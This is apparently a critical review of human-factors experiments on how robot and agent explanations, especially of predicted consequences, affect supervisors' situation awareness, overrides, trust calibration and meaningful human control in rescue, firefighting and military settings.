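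Zhang chose the combination with a counterfactual for the experiment, which was risky given how little the triage professionals had read. The combination contained both single explanations in full, so it was bound to give at least as much information as either. The firefighter also compared the examples in an interview rather than during a rescue, where a hard-to-understand explanation would be a greater disadvantage. He did say that explanations would help a leader more during the task than after it.

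### Better predictions but no more felt control

Zhang recruited 34 participants for the experiment on the Delft campus and through personal contacts. They ranked the characteristics of victims and then watched a robot apply their ranking in three rounds of rescues. Half saw the combined explanation, which changed with the available victims. The other half saw the same map, victims and reminder of their ranking, but no explanation. Neither group could overrule the robot or change the ranking once the rescues began.

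In a pilot with four people, the task was too easy, so Zhang made the robot faster, added victims, and hid each victim's details until the participant moved the mouse over that victim. After each round, participants answered questions modelled on SAGAT. The questions covered perception after the first round, understanding after the second and projection after the third. At the end, participants rated five statements about control.

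| Average result | With explanations (17 people) | Without (17 people) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, % correct | 40.20 | 26.47 | .036 |
| Overall situation awareness, % correct | 41.01 | 30.39 | .029 |
| Felt control, 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.12 | .869 |

The explanations seem to have helped people project what would happen next, but the effect is small in absolute terms. Each group had 17 people who answered six projection questions, giving 102 answers per group. The percentages correspond to 41 correct answers with explanations and 27 without, a difference of less than one answer per person.

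The questions also favoured the group with explanations. Two were about whom the robot would rescue next and why, which the consequential part of the explanation gave. Three were about what the robot would do if, for example, a victim's injury were more serious. The counterfactual part described a change in the ranking rather than in a victim, but it gave people practice in the same sort of reasoning. Only one question, about how long the next rescue would take, concerned something the explanation did not cover. Before the projection questions, participants also had ten seconds to look at the information on the screen. For one group this presumably included the explanation, so some of them may have read the answers there.

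The group without explanations got only 26 per cent of the answers right, although its members had chosen the ranking themselves and could see it on the screen. Four of the six questions had three possible answers, so guessing throughout would give a score of roughly a quarter. Apparently, people under time pressure have trouble working out what their own instructions imply. An agent that tells them could therefore be useful, even if they learn less about the future in general than the experiment suggests.

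The difference in overall awareness is harder to attribute to the explanations. The overall score averages the three levels, and more than half of the difference between the groups came from the questions on perception and understanding, such as how many victims there were and how many seconds the robot took to reach one of them. The explanations covered neither, so the group that received them may by chance have included more attentive people.

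### How much the null result tells

Zhang had expected the explanations to raise felt control by improving situation awareness. People with higher projection scores did tend to feel more in control, by 0.17 points for every ten points of projection in a statistical model that also accounted for whether they received explanations and for their gaming habits. If better projection causes people to feel more in control, the explanation group's lead of about 14 points in projection should have raised its felt control by roughly 0.23 points.

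An experiment of this size can't reliably detect such a small effect. Given how much individual ratings varied, the true effect of the explanations could plausibly be about 0.4 points in either direction. So the result rules out a large gain in felt control, but not the gain that Zhang's model implies. Projection may also have no effect on felt control, and people who find the task easy may both predict the robot better and feel more in control. Frequent players of computer games, for example, averaged 3.44 for felt control, compared with 2.96 for the others.

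Participants' comments suggest a simpler reason for the lack of an effect. Six said they felt uninvolved, and one complained that they could only watch the robot and not override its choice of victim. The triage professionals had made the same complaint about the autonomous agent. Zhang's robot therefore gave people more information but still no control over its decisions, which the professionals had missed most.

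Information alone may sometimes change how people feel. In an experiment by Pagliari and colleagues, people supervising an automated system felt more in control when it displayed what it was about to do. One message was just the word "AVOID" and an arrow. Zhang's participants had to read two sentences in a part of the screen that one participant found too far from the robot, and four said they sometimes missed information. A shorter message might have worked better, though it might not have given them any real control.

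The experiment also never varied the delay. The session lasted about 25 minutes, and participants could watch the robot apply their ranking from the first rescue onwards. One person in the group without explanations felt in control because the robot visibly followed the chosen values. The triage professionals had also said that they learned more from watching the autonomous agent than from reading its explanations. Consequential explanations should matter more when people cannot watch, for example when a robot will act on an instruction hours later or out of sight.

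### Consequential and counterfactual explanations compared

Everyone in the explanation group received both kinds of explanation, so the main results do not show what effect either kind would have had alone. Zhang tried to compare the two by asking these 17 people which part of the explanation better fitted each of four descriptions.

| Which part... | Consequential | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
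| is easier to understand | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| better shows what causes the robot's choice | 17.6% | 82.4% |
| better shows that the robot understood my values | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| better helps me predict the robot | 47.1% | 52.9% |

The 17 participants preferred the counterfactual on causality by 14 votes to 3, but split 9 to 8 on both understanding and prediction. The overall difference between the two explanations was not significant (*p* = .270).

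The preference on causality is interesting because the consequential part also included a cause. In the version participants judged, the robot said it would rescue one victim "because of" a certain characteristic. But the counterfactual describes a different ranking and so shows how the person's instruction affected the outcome, while the consequential part only states that it did. The counterfactual also shows which change would produce a different rescue, which the person would want to know if she disliked the first result.

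People formed these opinions after the rescues, when they could read both parts at leisure. Some had skipped the counterfactual while the robot was working. The shorter consequential statement might have been more useful to them under time pressure, and comparing separate groups could have shown whether it was.

### Explaining an instruction while it can still change

Thirteen of the 17 people who saw explanations agreed that these would help them set their values next time, but the experiment did not let them change their ranking after the robot explained its consequences. Someone who realised in the first round that she had ranked gender too high had to watch the robot apply the same ranking until the end.

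The simulations that van der Waa and colleagues proposed could instead show the results before the person commits. In the triage example, the professional would see that her answers sent the nurse to intensive care and the retired teacher to the ward. She could then limit her preferences to patients who are equally ill. This would give her control over the outcome, whether or not she felt any different.

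An experimenter could test this by letting people revise their instructions after seeing a few consequences, and then comparing the agent's decisions in new cases with the ones those people would have made themselves. A second group should be free to revise without seeing any consequences, since thinking again might by itself improve an instruction. Neither the triage studies nor Zhang's experiment made this comparison.

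## The firefighting experiment: consequences, overrides and trust

Zhang's participants could watch the robot apply their ranking but could not stop it. In the 2025 firefighting experiment, people could take any decision away from the robot, so the researchers could see whether reading about consequences changed what people did. Verhagen and colleagues found that people who saw potential consequences overrode the robot more often. The researchers interpret this as greater moral responsibility and better trust calibration. The evidence for the increase in overrides is fairly good, but the experiment could not show that trust became better calibrated.

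### Two robots with different thresholds

Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 laypeople from their university and through personal contacts. Most were aged 25 to 34, and 44 had a master's degree. Each participant supervised two robots, one after the other, as each robot searched a simulated building of 14 offices for victims. A countdown from 150 minutes showed how long the building would stand. Each simulated minute lasted six seconds, so a task took at most a quarter of an hour. Both robots followed the same fixed firefighting rules and differed only in how readily they handed decisions to the person.

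Besides choosing whether to extinguish or evacuate first, the team faced three kinds of decision. Every 20 minutes of game time, it had to choose between searching for victims and concentrating on the fires. Once, after 30 minutes, it had to decide whether to send firefighters in to look for the source of the fire. When the robot found a critically injured person, the team had to decide whether a firefighter could safely go in.

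The robots used a separate formula for each kind of decision to predict its moral sensitivity. Expert firefighters from Rotterdam named the features that mattered, and 54 people then rated different versions of the four situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely). The researchers fitted the formulas to 1,153 data points from this survey. For rescuing a critically injured person, the formula was

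*M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91*T*ₗ − 0.48*D*ₛ.

*R* is the number of minutes until the building collapses. *T*ₗ is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and *D*ₛ is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire; each is otherwise 0. Suppose that 40 minutes remain, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is close to the source. Then

*M* = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 − 0 − 0.48 = 3.99.

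The more cautious robot handed over every decision that scored above 3.5, so it would ask the person to make this one. The more autonomous robot handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make this one itself. Verhagen and colleagues based these thresholds on the 54 raters' answers about how comfortable they would be if a robot made each decision. On average, the raters went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a score of 4.2. The researchers treated this as the appropriate threshold and set one robot's threshold below it and the other's above it.

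The table follows the same victim as time runs out. The last column applies the 4.2 standard to a person supervising the more autonomous robot.

| Minutes left | Score | More cautious robot | More autonomous robot | Should the person take the decision back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.49 | Decides | Decides | No |
| 40 | 3.99 | Hands over | Decides | No |
| 35 | 4.24 | Hands over | Decides | Yes |
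| 15 | 5.24 | Hands over | Hands over | She already has it |

The formulas for choosing tactics and for finding the source also depended on what the team knew about victims:

*M* (tactics) = 0.37 + 3.74*V*ᵤ + 4.63*V*₁ + 4.65*V*ₘ + 0.002*R* + 0.39*L*ᵤ

*M* (source) = 3.58 + 2.27*V*ᵤ + 3.76*V*₁ + 3.26*V*ₘ − 0.020*R* − 0.61*T*ₕ − 1.48*T*ₗ

Here *V*ᵤ, *V*₁ and *V*ₘ stand for an unknown number of victims, one victim and several victims. *L*ᵤ is 1 if nobody knows where the fire started, and *T*ₕ is 1 if the temperature is above the safety threshold. If several people are known to be inside, the tactics score is always above 5.0, so even the more autonomous robot hands the decision to its supervisor. If their number is unknown, the score can't exceed 4.80, and that robot decides alone. A supervisor might well think the robot has more reason to ask her when it doesn't know how many people are inside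 than when it knows there are several.

Overall, the more cautious robot handed over 71 per cent of decisions and the more autonomous one 19 per cent. For every decision, the person saw a message with the situation, the options, the predicted score and who would decide. One group of participants saw only this message. A second also saw a feature attribution for the score. The third also saw potential good and bad consequences of both options, in a layout as similar as possible to the feature attribution.

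### What the explanations changed

The researchers measured capacity trust by asking people how well words such as "competent" and "reliable" described the robot, and moral trust by asking the same about words such as "ethical" and "sincere". They also recorded how often people kept the robot's choice of who should decide, and asked how much they agreed with those choices.

| Measure | Difference between explanations | Difference between robots |
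|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Not significant (*p* = .25) | Not significant (*p* = .34) |
| Moral trust | Not significant (*p* = .26) | Lower for the more autonomous robot (*p* < .005) |
| Stated agreement | Not significant | Lower for the more autonomous robot (*p* < .01) |
| Robot's choices left to stand | Fewest with consequences (*p* < .05) | Fewer for the more autonomous robot (*p* < .0001) |
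| Meaningful human control score | Not significant (*p* = .17) | Lower for the more autonomous robot (*p* < .05) |
| Victims rescued | Not significant (*p* = .14) | Not significant (*p* = .62) |

The explanations clearly affected only one of the six measures, how much people intervened. People who saw consequences intervened more than either of the other groups, mainly by making decisions themselves. The group with feature attributions did not differ significantly from the group with nothing extra, so the increase came from seeing consequences rather than from having more to read.

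Verhagen and colleagues had predicted that people would intervene more when the more autonomous robot explained consequences. Explaining consequences increased interventions across both robots, and the effect did not differ significantly between them (*p* = .22). They also charted how often people took decisions back at different levels of moral sensitivity. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took decisions back more often when the moral sensitivity score was above about 4.1, while the rate stayed flat in the other groups. With the more cautious robot, seeing consequences made only a modest difference.

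The rise above 4.1 is the most interesting result but one of the least certain. The researchers explored it after the main analysis and did not test it formally. Each point on the chart represents 25 decisions on average, and some represent only 12, where a single override changes the figure by eight percentage points. Every participant could see the predicted score, so the other groups could also have taken back the high-scoring decisions. If the pattern is real, seeing the consequences may have made people take the score more seriously.

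### How large the effect is

To find out which kind of intervention had increased, the researchers pooled everyone's decisions and tested whether behaviour was associated with explanation type. They found a statistically significant but weak association (χ²(4) = 27.90, *p* < .0001; Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). This may understate the effect where overrides were possible, because the pool apparently included decisions the robots had already handed over.

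The very small *p*-value is misleading for a different reason. The published figures imply a pool of about 1,900 decisions, or 26 per person. The test treats each of these as separate evidence, but a person who likes to be in charge will take back many decisions whatever she reads. A common correction divides the test statistic by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.5. The statistic then falls from 27.90 to about 8.0, below the 9.49 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Nobody has published the true value of *ρ*, so this is only an illustration.

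For the main finding, the researchers calculated each person's override rate with each robot and compared the groups' rates, rather than relying on the pooled test. This avoids counting the same person's habits many times. The analysis gives reasonable evidence that explaining consequences increased overrides, though it comes from groups of about 24 people in a single experiment.

### Why the control score could miss an improvement

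Verhagen and colleagues expected consequences to raise meaningful human control too. They measured it in five parts, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Operational control:** seven survey questions on matters such as keeping an overview, time pressure and discomfort with decisions.
- **Involvement:** the share of correct answers to questions about the situation.
- **Understanding of the agent:** the share of correct answers to questions about what the robot had done and would do.
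- **Interaction:** the share of decisions in which the person intervened, or refrained from intervening, as the 4.2 standard required.
- **Understanding of moral responsibility:** two questions on how responsible people held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes.

The overall score is the lowest of the five part scores, because a supervisor who feels fully responsible but has no idea what the robot is doing is not in control of it. With an average, her high score for responsibility would make up for her low score for understanding. But using the lowest score also means that the overall score doesn't change when only a higher-scoring part improves. In the following invented example, knowing the consequences helps a supervisor choose the right decisions to override.

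| Part | Without consequences | With consequences | With consequences and more time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Involvement | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Understanding of the agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interaction | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Moral responsibility | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Control score (lowest part)** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.45** |
| Average, for comparison | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

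Her interaction improves greatly in the second column, but her control score stays at 0.50 because she understands the robot no better than before. In the third column, taking over more decisions also puts her under more pressure, so her score falls even though she now overrides the robot when she should.

Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Understanding of the agent was the lowest-scoring part in 39 per cent of cases, far more often than any other. Many of its questions tested memory, such as which office the robot had found a mildly injured man in. An explanation of what may happen if the robot extinguishes the fire first is unlikely to help participants remember that. Participants answered eight questions about the agent per task, so one more correct answer would raise this part of the score by 12.5 percentage points.

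Interaction was the lowest-scoring part in only 2 of 50 cases with consequences, compared with 5 of 48 with feature attributions and 8 of 49 with nothing extra. But operational control was the lowest-scoring part in 24 per cent of cases with consequences and about 16 per cent in each of the other groups. Verhagen and colleagues think the additional decisions were mentally demanding and that training would help. Time pressure and discomfort also lower a person's control score in the survey, so someone may score lower because she makes difficult moral decisions herself. The lack of a significant effect on the overall score is therefore weak evidence that consequences do not improve control.

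### More overrides or better ones

Neither measure of trust differed significantly between the explanations. Verhagen and colleagues still suggest that explaining consequences improved trust calibration, because people took back more decisions as moral sensitivity rose. They had predicted that trust in the more autonomous robot would be lowest with consequences, since they thought the other messages might lead people to overestimate the robot. They say that better-informed people may have judged the robots more critically, which would make their trust more appropriate. This is possible, but the trust ratings don't show it.

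Measuring trust calibration requires an agent that is sometimes unreliable. Both robots in this experiment followed the same rules competently throughout, and people rated their capacity at 5.65 and 5.92 out of 7. There were therefore hardly any bad decisions for an explanation to help people spot. When people take decisions back from an agent that would have handled them well, this can just as easily indicate disuse as good calibration.

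The rescue results also can't show whether the additional overrides would lead to more or fewer deaths. Participants saved between 82 and 100 per cent of the victims, and most saved everyone, which left little room for improvement. The simulation also made firefighters turn back when somebody sent them into excessive danger. The researchers kept the task achievable on purpose, because large differences in success might have affected trust.

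The experiment does have a standard for who should make each decision, the score of 4.2. By this standard, showing consequences seems to have helped in only some cases. For decisions scoring above 4.1, people who saw consequences took more back from the more autonomous robot, mostly where the standard required it. One example is sending firefighters to look for the source of the fire after 30 minutes, with several known victims and a temperature close to the safety threshold. This scores 4.44, so the more autonomous robot would keep a decision the person should make.

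Explaining consequences also increased overrides at most of the lower levels, where the standard counted them as unnecessary. With the more cautious robot, every override counted as a mistake, because that robot kept only decisions scoring 3.5 or less. The paper reports how often interaction was the weakest part of the control score, but not each group's average rate of correct behaviour, which would show whether the useful overrides outweighed the unnecessary ones. The figures of 2, 5 and 8 cases are favourable, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

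The standard is also rather arbitrary for decisions near the threshold. In the rescue example, taking the decision back counted as wrong with 40 minutes left but right with 35, a difference of 30 seconds in real time. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say objectively when a moral decision belongs to a human, but say they based the threshold on people's comfort. They add that they used it only to calculate the rate of correct behaviour, so another value would probably change little. This is a good defence of the finding that overrides increased, which does not depend on the threshold, but it does not support the claim that people overrode better, which needs some such standard.

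The best argument for consequential explanations is that people who saw consequences began taking more decisions back at about 4.2, the point where people in the earlier survey had become uncomfortable with a robot deciding. If this holds up in a formal test, seeing consequences would help people keep the decisions that many think a human should make. That would benefit human control even if people's trust in the robots' competence stayed the same.

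### Why people took decisions back

Interviews with 22 of the participants give some support to this interpretation. Among people who had seen consequences, five of the reported reasons for taking decisions back concerned human control and responsibility. One participant said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." No such reasons are reported for the group that saw nothing extra. However, the group with feature attributions gave four, even though it did not override significantly more than the group that saw nothing extra.

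The paper lists no reasons concerning safety or task performance for the group given consequences, although these people had read about dangers such as a blocked exit. It lists two such reasons for each of the other groups. If consequences work by helping people foresee harm, one would expect safety to come up. The interviews are too few to rule this out, but they fit better with the idea that the consequences reminded people that a decision was a moral one.

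A list of possible harms might also simply make people nervous. The experiment had no group that read something equally alarming but uninformative, so it can't separate the effects of better understanding and alarm. It also didn't test whether people had learned the consequences. The situation awareness questions covered facts such as the number of victims rescued, the features that matter for each decision, and the right choice under the firefighting guidelines, but not what might happen after either option.

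The researchers wrote the consequences by hand, so the experiment shows how people respond to relevant, well-chosen ones. A robot that had to predict consequences itself would sometimes warn of the wrong danger, and people might then override it at the wrong time or stop reading its warnings.

Verhagen and colleagues defend their choice of participants and setting on practical grounds. Fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people, and testing in person kept participants engaged for the whole hour. The team also balanced the groups for age, gaming experience, risk-taking and general trust in technology. These points reasonably support the comparison between groups, but they do not show that fire officers, who already know the danger of a falling roof, would respond in the same way.

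### How much people wanted to be involved

The experiment's other conclusion, that people prefer more involvement to a more autonomous robot, has mixed support. Participants rated the more cautious robot as more moral (5.81 compared with 5.44 out of 7) and said they agreed more with its choices. But when asked directly, only 38 of the 72 had noticed any difference between the robots, although the cautious one handed over nearly four times as many decisions. Of these 38, 22 preferred the more cautious robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. So fewer than a third of all participants both noticed the difference and preferred more involvement.

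This matters for the proposal to let robots hand over decisions and people correct them. With the more autonomous robot, participants took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that, by the 4.2 standard, they should have made. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that the robot should hand over more decisions to begin with. That seems sensible, because a supervisor who doesn't notice that a robot rarely asks her is unlikely to compensate. Verhagen and colleagues also suspect that people would not want to make every decision, so the threshold can't go down to zero.

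### Other explanations in the same building

In 2024, five bachelor's students at Delft tested other kinds of explanation, each with 40 participants, in a version of the same simulation with a single robot. They compared their explanations with the feature attribution, shown as a bar chart. None of them tested explanations of consequences, but their results help show whether overrides increase with any additional explanation.

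Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added a description of the closest circumstances in which the robot would have made the opposite choice about who should decide. Wu calls this a contrastive explanation, but it is also counterfactual because it changes the conditions. Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, presented the information from the chart as text. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the robot's messages and simplified its charts each time the same kind of decision came up.

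| | Capacity trust, bar chart (0 to 7) | Capacity trust, new explanation | Interventions, bar chart | Interventions, new explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | 5.38 | 5.82 | 6% | 1.6% |
| Pietroianu | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6% | 8% |
| Ibanez | 5.38 | 5.53 | 6% | 2.9% |

Only Wu reports a significant difference in trust (*p* = .029), and that result is doubtful. The published statistics match a one-sided test for repeated measurements of the same people, but Wu compared two separate groups. An ordinary two-sided test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about .06. Satisfaction with the explanations was lower in the group with the contrast (3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.89). Pietroianu did not test the differences for significance, and the people who read text were better educated and more inclined to trust technology from the start. Ibanez found no significant differences.

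Two other theses also found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction. In Pandeva (2024), *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, the robot stated general rules about when it hands decisions over. For example, it gave the percentage of cases with a high temperature and a small distance in which the score stays below its threshold. Negrilă (2024), *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, showed the charts only on request.

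The five results are not independent. Pietroianu mentions that the participants who saw the bar chart were also used in other studies, and the matching figures suggest that most or all of the theses used the same 20 people for comparison. If those 20 trusted the robot unusually little, every new explanation would look better by comparison. More than half of them never intervened, so there was also little room for an explanation to reduce overrides.

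The theses seem to suggest that explaining a robot's score differently does little to make people intervene, which fits the 2025 experiment, where feature attributions made no clear difference either. But the theses can't show that other explanations would have failed where consequences succeeded. In 2025, consequences had the largest effect for decisions above 4.1. Ibanez's robot handed all of those decisions to the participants, and the other students' robots probably did too, since they shared the same software, so participants never had to take them back.

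Override rates are hard to interpret. Wu suggests that fewer interventions may reflect a better understanding of the robot. Pietroianu regards more interventions as a sign of healthy scepticism, and Verhagen and colleagues regard more overrides as better calibration. Each interpretation could be right, but a researcher who accepts them all can treat any change in the rate as an improvement. Pandeva and Ibanez explain the lack of differences in trust more simply, suggesting that people trusted the robot because it did its job well. Verhagen and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later.

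### From a recommendation to a requirement

Verhagen's 2026 dissertation reports the same results for the 2025 experiment but draws a stronger conclusion from them. The original paper recommends that agents explain potential consequences, while the dissertation's final summary treats such explanations as something responsible human-agent teamwork "requires". The experiment can't support this, because it found no significant effect of explanations on meaningful human control and compared consequences with only two alternatives. It did not test explanations that give reasons, for example, which might also prompt people to take responsibility.

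The dissertation's other experiments help explain the missing effect on trust. In one, 72 people worked with a virtual agent on simulated search and rescue tasks. They trusted and understood the agent more when it disclosed or explained information, and they didn't report a higher workload. That study included a silent agent, but in the firefighting experiment even the group given no extra information was told what the situation was, who would decide and how sensitive the decision was. A basic message may give people most of what they need to trust a competent robot, so that further explanation adds little.

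Another experiment comes closer to a proper test of trust calibration. Eighty people worked with an agent that let them down during the task, and Verhagen compared their trust over time with how trustworthy the agent was. In teams where person and agent acted jointly, trust did not return to its earlier level, but it seemed to follow the agent's trustworthiness more accurately. The same approach would work for consequential explanations. Researchers could have the robot make some bad decisions and see whether people who read about consequences took back those decisions in particular.

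Verhagen also built TEAMS, a system in which a real robot suggests three places to go next, explains the suggestions and lets the operator choose. According to the dissertation, the design is based on firefighters' expert knowledge and on the earlier experiments, especially their findings on adaptive explanations and human involvement. Four laypeople who used TEAMS in person preferred it to steering the robot by remote control. Another 26, who only watched videos, rated it worse than remote control for workload, situation awareness and usability. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos agreed with the four users. Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way for non-experts to judge such teamwork, though four users is a very small group to compare with 26 viewers.

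The dissertation is more cautious about how far the simulations apply to real fires. Most of its participants were laypeople who spent 10 to 15 minutes at a time with a simplified agent, whereas trust develops over repeated encounters. Verhagen therefore proposes long-term studies with firefighters at the Rotterdam brigade's test sites. Such studies could also show whether people still read the warnings in consequential explanations after seeing them many times. No participant in the 2025 experiment saw them that often.

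## Experiments that add predicted outcomes to an agent's display

The agents in many experiments on military vehicles are often wrong, unlike the firefighting robots, so researchers can use these experiments to test trust calibration directly. In a typical experiment, a volunteer commands several unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommends a plan that is sometimes bad. The researchers vary how much the agent's display reveals and count how often volunteers accept good advice and reject bad advice.

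### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report. The model, known as SAT, describes what an agent would have to show a person to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | In the burning office |
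|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | I am at the office door and will extinguish the fire first. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The smoke is spreading slowly and the victim is only mildly injured. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen and how sure it is | The fire should be out in four minutes. I am not sure the roof will hold. |

Level 3 comes close to a consequential explanation, since it includes the predicted consequences of the agent's plan. But it also covers facts about the agent itself, such as how often it has been wrong, which the agent can disclose without forecasting anything. The forecasts in these experiments also mostly concern fuel, time and mission success, while the firefighting robots listed harm to people.

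Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept more of an agent's good advice and reject more of its bad advice. They do not expect it to increase trust, because someone who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expect more information to mean more work, although an agent can save people some effort by calculating a plan's chances of success. They also suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. This would be a consequential explanation without reasons, which the 2025 firefighting experiment used.

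### Uncertainty and the rejection of bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment based on the model. Participants defended a base with unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent offered a recommended plan and an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong.

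*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives how often people accepted and rejected the advice. The last row of the table combines these rates in a ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
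| Bad advice rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Accepting every recommendation would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Adding reasons helped them with both good and bad advice. Adding uncertainties hardly changed how they treated good advice, but it led them to reject bad advice more often. Their trust was better calibrated, because the extra rejections were of the agent's mistakes. The improvement of 14 percentage points is modest in absolute terms. Each person saw three bad recommendations per level, so it means about four more correct rejections for every ten people.

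Trust in the agent's recommendations was higher with reasons and uncertainties than with the plan alone. Neither workload nor response time increased.

However, the highest level in this experiment added statements of what the agent did not know, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, rather than predictions of what would happen. The result therefore supports telling people where a forecast is weak, but provides little evidence on whether the forecast itself helps.

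Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task and again added reasons and then uncertainties to the display. With the fuller displays, people performed better and calibrated their trust better, and they did not report a significantly higher workload. But they took longer to respond, which the researchers attributed to the additional reading. The delay could matter in urgent situations, such as when a robot is about to enter a burning room, though it may not matter when planning a patrol.

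### Forecasts on top of reasons

Few experiments separate the effect of showing forecasts from the effect of showing uncertainties. Bhaskara describes a 2016 paper by Stowers and others that seems ideal for this. Its display first gave reasons, then added the projected success of both plans, and finally added uncertainties. People accepted good advice least often when they saw only reasons and most often when they saw all three. The paper didn't report the statistics, so it is unclear whether the forecasts made a real difference.

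A 2015 study by Wright and others, also in Bhaskara's review, had people choose routes for a team of soldiers. The fullest display included a bar graph of how each route would affect resource use over the whole mission. In one experiment, the graph made no difference to the resources people used. In another, people who saw it used significantly more fuel than people who saw only the agent's reasons. Bhaskara suggests that the forecast may have hindered them. But the review describes the task as arriving with enough fuel, and people who can see that they will have enough have less reason to save it, so using more may have been a sensible response to the forecast.

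The most favourable result comes from a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and others, in which people monitored a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Red blocks beside an icon showed the robot's forecast of how much of a resource it would lose, from one block for a small loss to three for a severe one. When the display added these forecasts to the robot's reasons, people correctly answered more questions about the robot's reasoning and what would happen next. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not change.

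This experiment has the same weakness as Zhang's rescue experiment, because its projection questions covered the kind of information the display contained. Participants also made no decisions about the robot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped it at the right moments.

Selkowitz and others also tested a version that showed uncertainties as half-transparent blocks. Neither awareness nor trust was significantly higher with this version than with the simpler displays. Bhaskara suggests that the additional information overwhelmed people. That goes beyond the data, because the version with uncertainties did not differ significantly from the version without them either. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) are more careful in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reporting only that trust did not increase further when they added uncertainty.

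Two other comparisons found no benefit from forecasts. Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Bass and others on automated air traffic control, in which marking the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped people, but adding its projected path did not significantly improve their accuracy. In another experiment, a robot told people either that it was turning because it saw an obstacle, or that it was doing so to avoid colliding with the obstacle it saw. The longer message did not improve situation awareness, which is unsurprising because people can easily guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle. A forecast is more likely to help if it tells people something they couldn't have worked out, such as that iron may fall from the roof.

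Together, these studies give some evidence that forecasts help people know what an agent expects, but no good evidence that forecasts help people who already know the agent's reasons decide correctly whether to accept its advice.

### Fuller displays and more agreement

Later experiments at the University of Western Australia used many more decisions per person, so they measure more precisely how people respond to bad advice. In one of them, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and allow for factors such as rain. An agent recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time.

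In half of the missions, the agent showed only how much weight it gave each criterion. In the other half, it also showed which factors it had considered, how it expected them to affect each vehicle, and which vehicle it judged better on each criterion. The table gives the results for the 64 students who received no information about the agent's confidence. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

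| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Right decisions overall | 82% | 87% |
| Share of overrides that fell on bad advice | 62% | 73% |

With the fuller display, people decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the agent more. With the basic display, they scored no higher than the 84 per cent they had reached in practice missions without an agent. They also overrode the agent less often with the fuller display, in about 25 missions out of 100 instead of 29, yet made better decisions. In the firefighting experiment, by contrast, people who read about consequences overrode the robot more often, and it was unclear whether they decided better.

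Almost all of the improvement came from people accepting good advice, though. The agent's mistakes came from overlooking a factor or miscalculating its effect, so the fuller display contained evidence of every mistake. If the agent had overlooked the rain, for example, its graph had no rain symbol. People had up to 25 seconds to catch this by comparing the graph with the map, but they caught no more mistakes than before. Something missing from a display is hard to notice, and this would also apply to a robot that lists the consequences of extinguishing a fire but leaves out the effect on the roof.

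Tatasciore and colleagues report that people also tended to agree more with the agent in two of their earlier experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and others, people with a fuller display rejected bad advice less often and were worse at telling good advice from bad. A detailed calculation can evidently make even bad advice look well founded. The display in the 2024 experiment may have encouraged this by putting a green border around the vehicle the agent rated better on each criterion.

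The benefit of a fuller display also depends on how reliable people believe the agent to be. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023), participants were told before each block of missions how reliable the agent would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, a fuller display helped people reject bad advice when they knew the agent was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People probably didn't examine the display closely when they expected the advice to be right. A fire brigade could face this problem with a robot that has done well for months, because the supervisor would have little reason to read its forecasts carefully and could miss a mistake.

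None of the Western Australian results separates the effect of forecasts from the effect of reasons, because the fuller display added both together. Either could explain the improvement or the increase in agreement.

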